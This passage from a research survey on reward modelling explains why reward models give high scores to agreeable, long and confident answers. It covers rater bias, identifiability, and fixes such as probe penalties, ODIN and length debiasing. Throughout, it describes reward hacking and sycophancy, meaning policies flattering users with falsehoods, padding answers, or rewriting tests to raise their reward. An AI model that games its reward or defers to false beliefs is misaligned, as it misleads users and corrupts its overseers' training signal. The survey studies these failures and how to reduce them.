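Real preference data leave far more than two weights undetermined. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models averaged more than 26,000 matches each over 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in one comparison, though OpenAI's rankings gave somewhat more. That is too little data for any method to estimate a separate score for each answer, so the reward model has to infer scores from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text.

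Everything then depends on how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter later. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that a comparison of two scores is meaningful only if similar training comparisons connect the answers or their features. Pukdee and colleagues turn this idea into a number, the connectivity of a dataset:

$$\lambda = \min_{f,g}\ \frac{\text{mean squared difference between the gaps of } f \text{ and } g \text{ on training pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ across test answers to the same prompt}}$$

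Here f and g are any two score functions the network could learn. A connectivity λ near zero means that two functions can agree on all the training pairs and still disagree on the test answers. In the worked example, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) give identical gaps in training but disagree on the test answers, so λ is exactly 0. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the error of the learned gaps is proportional to 1/λ, so it guarantees nothing when λ is 0.

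They also measured connectivity on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all the models on answers from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
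| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose comparisons concentrate on safety, have low connectivity to the general instructions in the test and the lowest accuracy. But PKU-SafeRLHF is slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity, and four datasets are too few to establish much of a trend. The test labels also came from another reward model, so the accuracy figures don't reflect any fault that both models share.

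### What unlimited data would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what ambiguity would remain with infinitely many comparisons, for agents that move through a finite set of states and earn a reward at each step. It treats an ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result when used. By this standard, the constant for each prompt is harmless when the reward trains a policy, but the split between correctness and length isn't.

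The results on comparisons are fairly encouraging. If raters follow the logistic choice rule and compare all possible stretches of behaviour, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. If they compare only complete runs from a starting state, their choices determine everything about the reward except how it is spread over the steps of a run and its value for steps the agent can never reach. How the reward is spread doesn't affect which run is better.

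The raters' inconsistency helps because an 88 to 12 split shows how much better one option is, whereas the choices of someone who always picks the better option show only the order. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that noise-free choices can fail to identify the reward when raters judge by the total reward of each stretch of behavior.

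Pairwise comparison therefore does not inherently produce ties between answers of different quality. The proofs require unlimited data and raters who behave exactly as the model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. They add that when a reward function is used in situations very different from those in which it was learned, its values depend mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies. The smallest-norm tie results from one such tendency.

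Xing drops the assumption that raters examine every pair equally well. The log-odds of their choice become

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

where Δ* is the gap they would see after careful thought, β is the attention they give the pair (unrelated to the β of the KL penalty), and η is a default, such as a liking for a familiar format. Two answers may be hard to compare because they are close in quality, or because the difference is hidden. A true gap of 0.08 with full attention of 1 and a true gap of 4 with an attention of 0.02 both give log-odds of 0.08, and raters choose the better answer 52 percent of the time in either case. The labels are the same, so the score gap is too.

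In general, if defaults can take any value, any assignment of rewards to answers, even one that ranks them backwards, can reproduce the raters' choices exactly with some set of defaults. Without defaults, the majority vote determines which answer in each compared pair has the higher reward, but not by how much, and an even split is compatible with a gap of any size in either direction. A larger network or a better estimator can't resolve this, because the labels don't contain the necessary information.

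Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters prefer the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose raters prefer A to B and A to C 60 percent of the time, but B to C 88 percent of the time because C's fault is easy to spot. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives scores of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the best answer scores slightly below the second best.

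Labels from inattentive raters can still contain a signal, but detecting it takes many more of them. By Xing's bound, identifying the better of two answers with at most a 5 percent chance of error takes at least 4 labels if raters pick the better one 73 percent of the time, and at least 507 if they pick it 52 percent of the time. A reward model is usually trained on one label per pair, though it can pool evidence from similar pairs.

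Other measurements could supply some of the information the labels lack. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A person's choice carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was than the other. Response time carried some, falling from 2.2 seconds for equally close bars to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, so the experiment doesn't show that response times would expose a persuasive falsehood.

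### Is it enough to get the order right?

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this precision is unnecessary. Developers use a reward model to pick better answers over worse ones, so its scores only need to put answers in the right order. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward keeps that order, so best-of-N would choose the same answer with it. They call this property order consistency, and they prove that a model whose rankings agree closely enough with the raters' labels will mostly agree with the true order.

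This is a fair reply to concerns about the exact size of a score gap, but it doesn't address ties. Order consistency requires the better answer to score strictly higher, so a tie violates it.

The proof also assumes that raters are right at least half the time, and more often as the true gap grows. Xing's example violates this assumption because raters judge B against C, with a true gap of 1, more accurately than A against C, with a gap of 2. A flattering falsehood that most raters prefer also violates it. Achieving order consistency therefore depends on larger differences being easier for raters to notice, which is doubtful for exploits because they succeed by hiding their faults.

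The guarantee also requires the model to agree with more than 85 percent of the labels, whereas OpenAI's reward models predicted 72 percent of their contractors' choices. The order may still be right at that level of agreement, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### What the Proxy Compression Hypothesis adds

Wang and colleagues call their account of reward hacking the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Some answers should tie because they are equally good, but compression into one score can't by itself explain why an exploit ties with a genuine answer. In the worked example, the model that values only correctness and the one that produces the tie both output a single number. Which model training produces depends on the comparison pairs and on how the network represents them.

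Wang and colleagues also propose that easily measured features, such as length or a deferential tone, are the most likely to survive compression. In their hypothesis, optimisation then moves the policy towards these features because they are easier to produce than real quality. Finally, the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other, which can entrench shared blind spots.

The claim about easily produced features is the most useful part, because it predicts which ties will matter. It could be wrong, for instance if policies routinely adopted exploits that were harder to produce than good answers. Mutual adaptation is less essential, because a policy can exploit an evaluator that doesn't change. Beigi and colleagues kept their reward model fixed, and all three exploits still became more common. Adaptation may still make the problem worse.

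Wang and colleagues define the "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward for a single answer. Under a Bradley-Terry model, this gap has no fixed value, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes the gap but not the preferences the model predicts. Only the difference between the proxy gaps of two answers to the same prompt is meaningful.

The hypothesis is most useful for organising the field. Under it, sycophancy and verbosity are both exploits of surface features, and rewriting tests is an attack on the environment. But it attributes compression to limited model capacity, pass/fail checks and short context windows, and a remedy for one of these causes may not address another.

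### Three causes of a tie

Biased raters can produce a tie even when the reward model predicts their choices perfectly. In Xing's terms, suppose the correct answer has a true lead of 2, raters give the pair an attention of 0.5, and they have a default of 1 in favour of agreement. Attention reduces the lead to 1, which the default cancels, so the raters split evenly and the best score gap is 0. More labels from the same raters would confirm the tie. Breaking it requires changing the raters' choices, for example by using better-informed raters or allowing more time for each comparison.

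Correlated features produce ties when the raters choose soundly but the pairs don't show which feature their choices were based on. The problem is the selection of pairs, so adding comparisons that separate the features can fix it without changing the raters' standards, as the short correct answers did in the worked example.

The reward model may also lack information it needs to tell two answers apart, and neither better raters nor better pairs will fix that. Suppose a user asks when a museum closes today, and the two answers are "at six" and "at four". Each is right on half the days of the year. Raters look up the opening hours and choose correctly every time, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, not the date. The same answer wins on half the days and loses on the other half, so the training loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. A larger network would give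 the same result, because the missing input is the date or access to the museum's timetable.

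## Why do agreeable answers score well?

Most of the evidence suggests that sycophancy originates with the raters. People who compare two answers tend to prefer the one that agrees with the user, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found an early sign of this in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the rater's choice from these features with a regression that has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model:

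$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i than answer B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if GPT-4 detected no difference. The weight αᵢ is estimated from the data. The sum is a score gap built from named features, and it predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 percent.

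An advantage on any single feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, from 50 to 56 percent, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone ranked higher in some variants of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so these two preferences conflict when the truth contradicts the user.

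The result depends on GPT-4's labels. If an agreeing answer was also more accurate but GPT-4 didn't label it that way, the regression would wrongly attribute votes for its accuracy to agreement.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also built cases in which a truthful reply had to contradict the user. They collected 266 misconceptions, wrote prompts in which a user states one of them, and prepared three kinds of reply: a bare correction ("That seems wrong to me."), a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive paragraph that agrees with the user. To make the agreeing paragraphs convincing, they sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

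The reward model behind Claude 2 scored paragraphs that agreed with a misconception above one-line corrections 95 percent of the time. The comparison was uneven, since a one-line correction gives the reader no information beyond the objection. Corrections with explanations usually scored above the agreeing paragraphs, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing paragraphs still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

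Five crowd workers then judged each pair, which consisted of a correction with an explanation and a paragraph agreeing with the misconception. The workers weren't the users who had stated the misconception, and they had instructions not to check facts elsewhere. They tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues concluded that more feedback from non-experts may not be enough to remove sycophancy.

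On the hardest misconceptions, agreeable answers may score well partly because of the raters and partly because the reward model itself has the facts wrong. The researchers graded difficulty by the probability that Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. That probability was below 1 percent for 76 percent of the misconceptions, so a model of that ability usually has the relevant fact right. The hardest misconceptions are those Claude 2 rated most plausible, and a reward model of similar ability may get them wrong too.

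A prompt recovered some of the lost accuracy. When the researchers preceded the conversation with a request to judge factual accuracy regardless of what the user believes, the same reward model selected truthful answers more often. Its weights hadn't changed, so it already had information about the truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

### From votes to average scores

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which property of the votes decides whether a reward model favours agreement. They take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief and divide the base policy's answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. A mixed pair consists of one answer from each group. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds with which raters prefer the agreeing answer:

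$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a,c}\left[\log \frac{P(a \succ c)}{1 - P(a \succ c)}\right]$$

In this formula, a is an agreeing answer and c is a correcting one, each sampled in proportion to how often the base policy produces it. P(a ≻ c) is the share of raters who prefer a to c. If 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeing answer in every such pair, B is 0.41.

Their Theorem 4 applies when some set of scores can reproduce all the raters' choices. In that case, agreeing answers get a higher average score than corrections exactly when B is positive. This is because the best score gap for each pair equals the log-odds of the raters' choice, so the average gap over all mixed pairs is B. This average gap also equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections.

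Theorem 5 covers votes that no set of scores fits perfectly:

$$\text{average gap} \;\geq\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Here ε is the average error of the model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all these probabilities, real and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. This bound matters because a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 can cause a large error in the score. With δ at 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, agreement is certain to score higher on average once B exceeds 0.22.

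Below that threshold, the sign of B doesn't always show which kind of answer scores higher on average. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing answers and two corrections in which B is 0.32, but the agreeing answers score 0.07 lower on average. Raters prefer the correction in three of the four pairs that match an agreeing answer with a correction. B is still positive because the agreeing answer wins 98 percent of the votes in the fourth pair.

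Both theorems assume unlimited comparisons and a network that can represent any score function. Under these assumptions, a developer could cover both sides of every issue equally and still train a reward model that favours agreement. This is because B measures deference to whoever is asking, so it can be positive both for a user who affirms a claim and for one who denies it.

### Many mild wins and a few heavy losses

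A majority for agreement doesn't guarantee that B is positive. Suppose that, for the user who believes the glass in church windows flows, the base policy's agreeing answers come in two kinds. Most offer a plausible mechanism, and raters slightly prefer them to a correction. The rest are empty praise, which almost nobody prefers. All corrections are equally good.

| Agreeing answers | Share | Votes won against a correction | Log-odds | Contribution to B |
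|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible mechanism | 90% | 60% | 0.405 | 0.365 |
| Empty praise | 10% | 1% | −4.595 | −0.460 |
| All | 100% | 54% | | −0.095 |

Agreement wins 54 percent of all votes and a majority in nine pairs out of ten, yet the average agreeing answer scores about 0.1 below the average correction. This is because scores are on a log-odds scale, where heavy losses have a large effect on the average. A fall from 2 to 1 percent of the votes lowers the score by 0.70, nearly as much as a fall from 60 to 40 percent, which lowers it by 0.81. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however large the majority for agreement is.

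The outcome also depends on what the base policy writes. If empty praise made up 5 percent of the agreeing answers instead of 10, B would be 0.16 and agreement would score higher on average, even though no rater changed their mind about any answer.

A negative B is weak protection in any case, because the plausible agreeing answers still score 0.41 above the corrections, and strong optimisation selects the highest-scoring answers whatever their group's average.

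### How often do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured the average gap for three public reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from the question-answering part of a benchmark released by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the assistant's previous answer and asks "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first.

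Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so a larger model didn't help within this range of sizes.

Failure is common, occurring on about a third of such prompts, but these reward models scored the corrections higher on most prompts, so they don't generally prefer flattery. Best-of-N selection raised sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had the higher average score and lowered it on the others. These figures are a better guide to how often the problem arises than the counts from Beigi and colleagues, because Shapira and colleagues didn't discard low-scoring answers.

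The percentage records only which group scored higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3. If the two groups were truly tied on a prompt, agreement would come out ahead by chance about half the time, so some of the 30 to 40 percent may be near-ties. The two instructions may also have produced answers that differed in more than agreement. The first was not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which favours a confident tone, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. A few prompts have no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user guesses that the assistant's favourite colour is blue.

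The researchers also collected no human votes on these answers, so nobody knows B for these prompts. The experiment shows that public reward models often favour agreement, but the claim that raters caused this preference rests on the theorems and on the earlier evidence from Sharma and colleagues.

### How much is due to the raters?

A rater might choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder to the user, even though the rater knows it is wrong. Or the rater might share the user's misconception and believe the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions contribute much of the bias, it will be strongest when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves.

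To illustrate the possible size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that each rater picks the answer matching their own belief 90 percent of the time and that 20 percent of the population holds a certain misconception. Independent raters would then choose the answer that agrees with the misconception 26 percent of the time, for a best score gap of −1.05. A user who holds the misconception and rates the replies to their own question would choose that answer 90 percent of the time, for a gap of +2.2, which reverses the ranking.

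Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the conjecture. A test would need both the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters to judge the same answers. Independent raters wouldn't solve the whole problem, since the crowd workers in the misconception experiment were independent and still sometimes chose the falsehood. The question matters in practice because users of chat products rate replies to their own messages, and because OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025 and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

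If sycophancy comes from human raters, reward models that learn from AI preferences might be less prone to it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) offer a small piece of evidence in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They asked a language model to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and measured how much this claim changed the tone of the comments. When they selected the best of N comments with UltraRM, a reward model trained on human and AI preferences, the tone followed the user's opinion more closely as N grew. With Starling-RM, which was trained only on AI preferences, the tone followed it less closely as N grew.

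This fits the explanation based on raters but doesn't prove it. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM, which has 7 billion parameters to UltraRM's 13 billion, may not have been capable enough to learn a preference for sycophancy. They also note that the language model that supplied Starling-RM's preferences had sycophantic tendencies.

Raters' choices also can't account for every kind of sycophantic behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from the base model to the final release. They found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models and present in every version that had gone through later training. That training includes imitation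 of example answers as well as preference optimisation, so a policy can learn this behaviour from more than one source. Sharma and colleagues likewise saw sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. They add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it during reinforcement learning, but the sycophancy remained.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

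Replacing biased raters is often impractical, so Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would produce, under the condition that it agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. Theorem 6 proves that exactly one such policy exists and that developers can reach it by subtracting an amount λ from the reward of every answer that endorses the user's false belief:

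$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{agreeing}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{correcting}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}\right\}$$

The averages are over the base policy's answers, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight.) In the church-window example, with corrections at a score of 0, λ is 0.39 when β is 0.1, which nearly cancels the plausible agreeing answers' lead of 0.41. When β is 100, optimisation is so weak that only the average scores matter, and λ is 0 because agreement already scores lower on average.

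The penalty is minimal in that it leaves the ranking within each group unchanged and does not lower the score for agreeing with a user who is right. Applying it requires detecting agreement and knowing which users are wrong. The second is harder, since some raters fail at it. The detector also has to stay reliable under optimisation, because a policy may learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing.

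The condition also only stops agreement from increasing, so a policy could meet it and still be as sycophantic as the base policy. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the penalty in training, so we don't know whether it preserves more quality than a cruder correction.

Papadatos and Freedman tested a penalty, but only with best-of-N. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the reward model's internal activations, to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. They needed access to the activations and 398 labelled examples, including some in which the user was right, so that the probe wouldn't treat all agreement as sycophancy. The probe classified 94 percent of the test examples correctly. They then subtracted a multiple of its output from the reward, chosen so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward.

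On 300 poems, with N up to 32, UltraRM's own score increased sycophancy, while the penalised score reduced it. Starling-RM's own score already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further. Shapira and colleagues cite these results as support for their approach. The results support penalising sycophancy in general more than they support the specific amount in Theorem 6, because Papadatos and Freedman chose their multiple by a rule of thumb.

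The test also favoured the probe, because one of the four sets of training examples consisted of comments on poems, so the probe had seen similar text. Papadatos and Freedman didn't train a policy against the penalised reward. Doing so would have given the policy many more chances to find answers that the probe scores wrongly. They left the effect on overall quality for later work, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

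A single probe may also miss some forms of sycophancy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three hypothesised modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the text told the modes apart with 57.8 percent accuracy, while the model's internal representations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onwards. If reward models also represent these modes separately, a probe trained on one could leave the others unpenalised.

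### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) replaces the raters and the reward model with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule designed for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. The rule rewards respondents for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

The researchers show a language model a true/false question together with a user's opinion and sample 64 responses. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". The reward for response i, which gives answer k, is

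$$r_i = \log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\bar{x} \,\|\, y_i\right)$$

where x̄ₖ is the share of the group that gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that the group predicted for it, and yᵢ is the response's own prediction. The second term penalises inaccurate predictions.

Suppose the user wrongly believes that a statement is true, 40 of the 64 responses agree, and every response predicts 75 percent for "true". The 24 responses that disagree make up 37.5 percent of the group, more than the predicted 25 percent, so each gets a reward of 0.37. The 40 that agree make up 62.5 percent, less than the predicted 75 percent, so each gets −0.22. Training then makes the honest answer more likely, although nobody supplied the correct answer. The reward would instead favor the user's view if that view were more common than predicted, which Mytsyk and colleagues expect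 early in training, before the predictions become accurate.

On their benchmark, the share of questions on which the user's opinion changed the model's answer fell from 23 to 4 percent, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. The Bayesian Truth Serum performed comparably to two methods that train on correct answers but needed considerably more computation. The test set had only 100 questions, the researchers trained each configuration once, and two of their runs collapsed onto a single answer.

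Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest answers score higher on average than sycophantic ones in sufficiently large groups of sampled responses. The proof treats each response as a respondent that shares prior beliefs with the others and tries to maximise its own score. It doesn't establish that training will reduce sycophancy. The scoring rule also gives the same scores to a group that always tells the truth and one that always states the opposite, so the method relies on starting with a mostly honest model.

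The reward requires answers that a program can count, such as true or false. Mytsyk and colleagues adapted a benchmark of multi-turn conversations by forcing a choice between two options at every turn. They didn't measure the effect on open-ended writing, where developers depend most on learned scores.

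## Why do long and confident answers score well?

Long and confident answers often deserve their high scores. People who know a subject usually have more to say about it and hedge less, so length and confidence tend to correlate with quality in preference data. A reward model that favours them has learned a real pattern in its training data, but it scores an answer too highly when the answer is long or sounds confident without showing knowledge of the subject.

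### When length is evidence

Suppose a complete answer to a question contains five facts, each fact takes 20 tokens, and no answer is padded. A 60-token answer then contains three facts and a 100-token answer contains all five, so a reward model could grade these answers perfectly by counting tokens. Anything beyond 100 tokens would be padding. The length of a complete answer depends on the question. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" needs one fact, while instructions for replacing a bicycle chain might need twenty and run to 400 tokens.

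Token count also stops being a useful measure of quality once a policy in training pads its answers, because repetition can raise the count as much as added facts do.

In real preference data, the link between length and preference is modest. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 56 to 63 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset. We can't tell from these counts whether raters valued the extra detail or mistook length for detail. According to *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that a simple spurious correlation explains length bias poorly, and that it is better to separate an answer's desirability from its information density.

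### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of data. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains synthetic dialogues, in which a language model wrote the worse answers after a prompt such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

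| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO against the base policy | 58% | 58% | 63% |
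| Win rate of a policy rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the reward model predicted people's choices less than 6 percentage points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Its scores followed length far more closely than the raters' choices did.

To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average score in each bin before and after training. Any gain within a bin must come from something other than length. On WebGPT, such gains made up 2 percent of the total, so nearly all the reward gain came from writing longer answers.

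That figure is uncertain because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few bins contained answers from both before and after training. When the researchers tripled the weight of the KL penalty, answers averaged 120 tokens and the share not due to length rose to only 15 percent. The share was higher on Stack because the base policy's answers there were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

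The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of that length gets 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5. Policies trained on this formula did about as well as those trained on a learned reward, as judged by simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models.

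Two other results suggest that the judges were responding to more than length. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the base policy gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons, while the policy trained only on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy averaged 167 tokens and won 53 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, so the policy has to reach the target length by describing more. If they are right, a reward based only on length still produced some real detail.

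One attempted fix was to balance the training data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. It worked on only one of the three datasets. On Stack, it removed the correlation between score and length. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the base policy and beat standard PPO in 57 percent of comparisons. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

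To find the reason, the researchers examined how reward models treat individual training pairs. Most pairs had a score gap near zero. Those with large gaps mostly followed the length rule, including those where the model was confidently wrong. Reward models seem to learn length, an easy feature, from a minority of pairs and to learn little from the rest.

### A separate head for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. An ordinary reward model ends in one weighted sum of its activations. ODIN has two, a quality head and a length head, and trains their total on the raters' choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss pushes length into one head and out of the other:

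$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \left|\rho(r_Q, \text{len})\right| - \rho(r_L, \text{len})$$

In this formula, ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, r_Q is the quality head's output and r_L is the length head's. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the length head's output correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's output doesn't correlate with it at all. A third loss keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head.

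In tests with 7-billion-parameter models and human comparisons from the OpenAssistant project, ODIN cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. Once answers averaged at least 210 tokens, GPT-4 rated policies trained on ODIN's quality head above other policies of the same average length, even baselines with a length penalty and a larger tuning budget. Eight college students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred ODIN's.

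The near-zero correlation makes the separation look more complete than it was, because the quality head still favoured length more than the raters did. It agreed with raters 82 percent of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 45 percent of the time when they preferred the shorter one, up from 39 percent for the ordinary reward model. Since raters preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of the test pairs, these figures imply that the quality head picked the longer answer in about 73 percent of pairs, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary model.

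Both results can be true because the correlation is calculated across answers to different prompts, whereas a preference is between two answers to the same prompt. Scores can be uncorrelated with length over a whole batch and still be higher for the longer answer in most pairs.

### The bonus flattens, but not always at 100 tokens

A length penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per token is accurate only if every extra token adds the same bonus. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this by training reward models on Anthropic's HH data and then training a small network to predict each answer's score from its length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

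The example with five facts would produce a curve of this shape, but the shape doesn't prove that the reward model detected where useful detail ended. The curve is an average over many prompts, so it could flatten because padding becomes more common in long answers or because the model learned little about lengths that were rare in its training data.

The 100-token mark also doesn't hold in every setting. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens, and most of the gain in reward came from the longer answers, so scores there must have kept rising well past 100 tokens.

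Zhao and colleagues used the fitted curve to correct the reward model. They trained it to predict raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. The table compares their method with a fixed penalty per token and with ODIN, all on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is an estimate based on the accuracies and the 58 percent of test pairs in which the raters preferred the longer answer.

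| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

The fitted curve brought the model close to the raters' own rate of 58 percent, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers then used each reward model to label the preference pairs for training a policy. With the fitted curve, the policy's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and its win rate, adjusted for GPT-4's preference for length, rose from 58.6 to 62.2 percent.

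A reward model can match the raters' average preference for length and still pick the longer answer in the wrong pairs. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether a good score should be independent of length, since people often prefer thorough answers and sometimes ask for them.

### Newer reward models penalise padding

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including an 8-billion-parameter model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they wrote. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older, weaker model from 2023, built on DeBERTa.

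The length test used school maths problems, where an answer can be made longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution and a wrong one, averaging 171 and 184 words, and then expanded the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or padded.

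The next table gives the share of comparisons in which the correct answer scored higher. In the fourth column, the correct answer opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the wrong one is direct. The last column shows how often the model favored a user's wrong suggestion on questions it got right without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins | Hedged correct answer wins | Sides with a wrong user |
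|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 32.0% | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 25.4% | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 47.1% | 23.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 35.1% | 58.3% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 26.5% | 30.8% |

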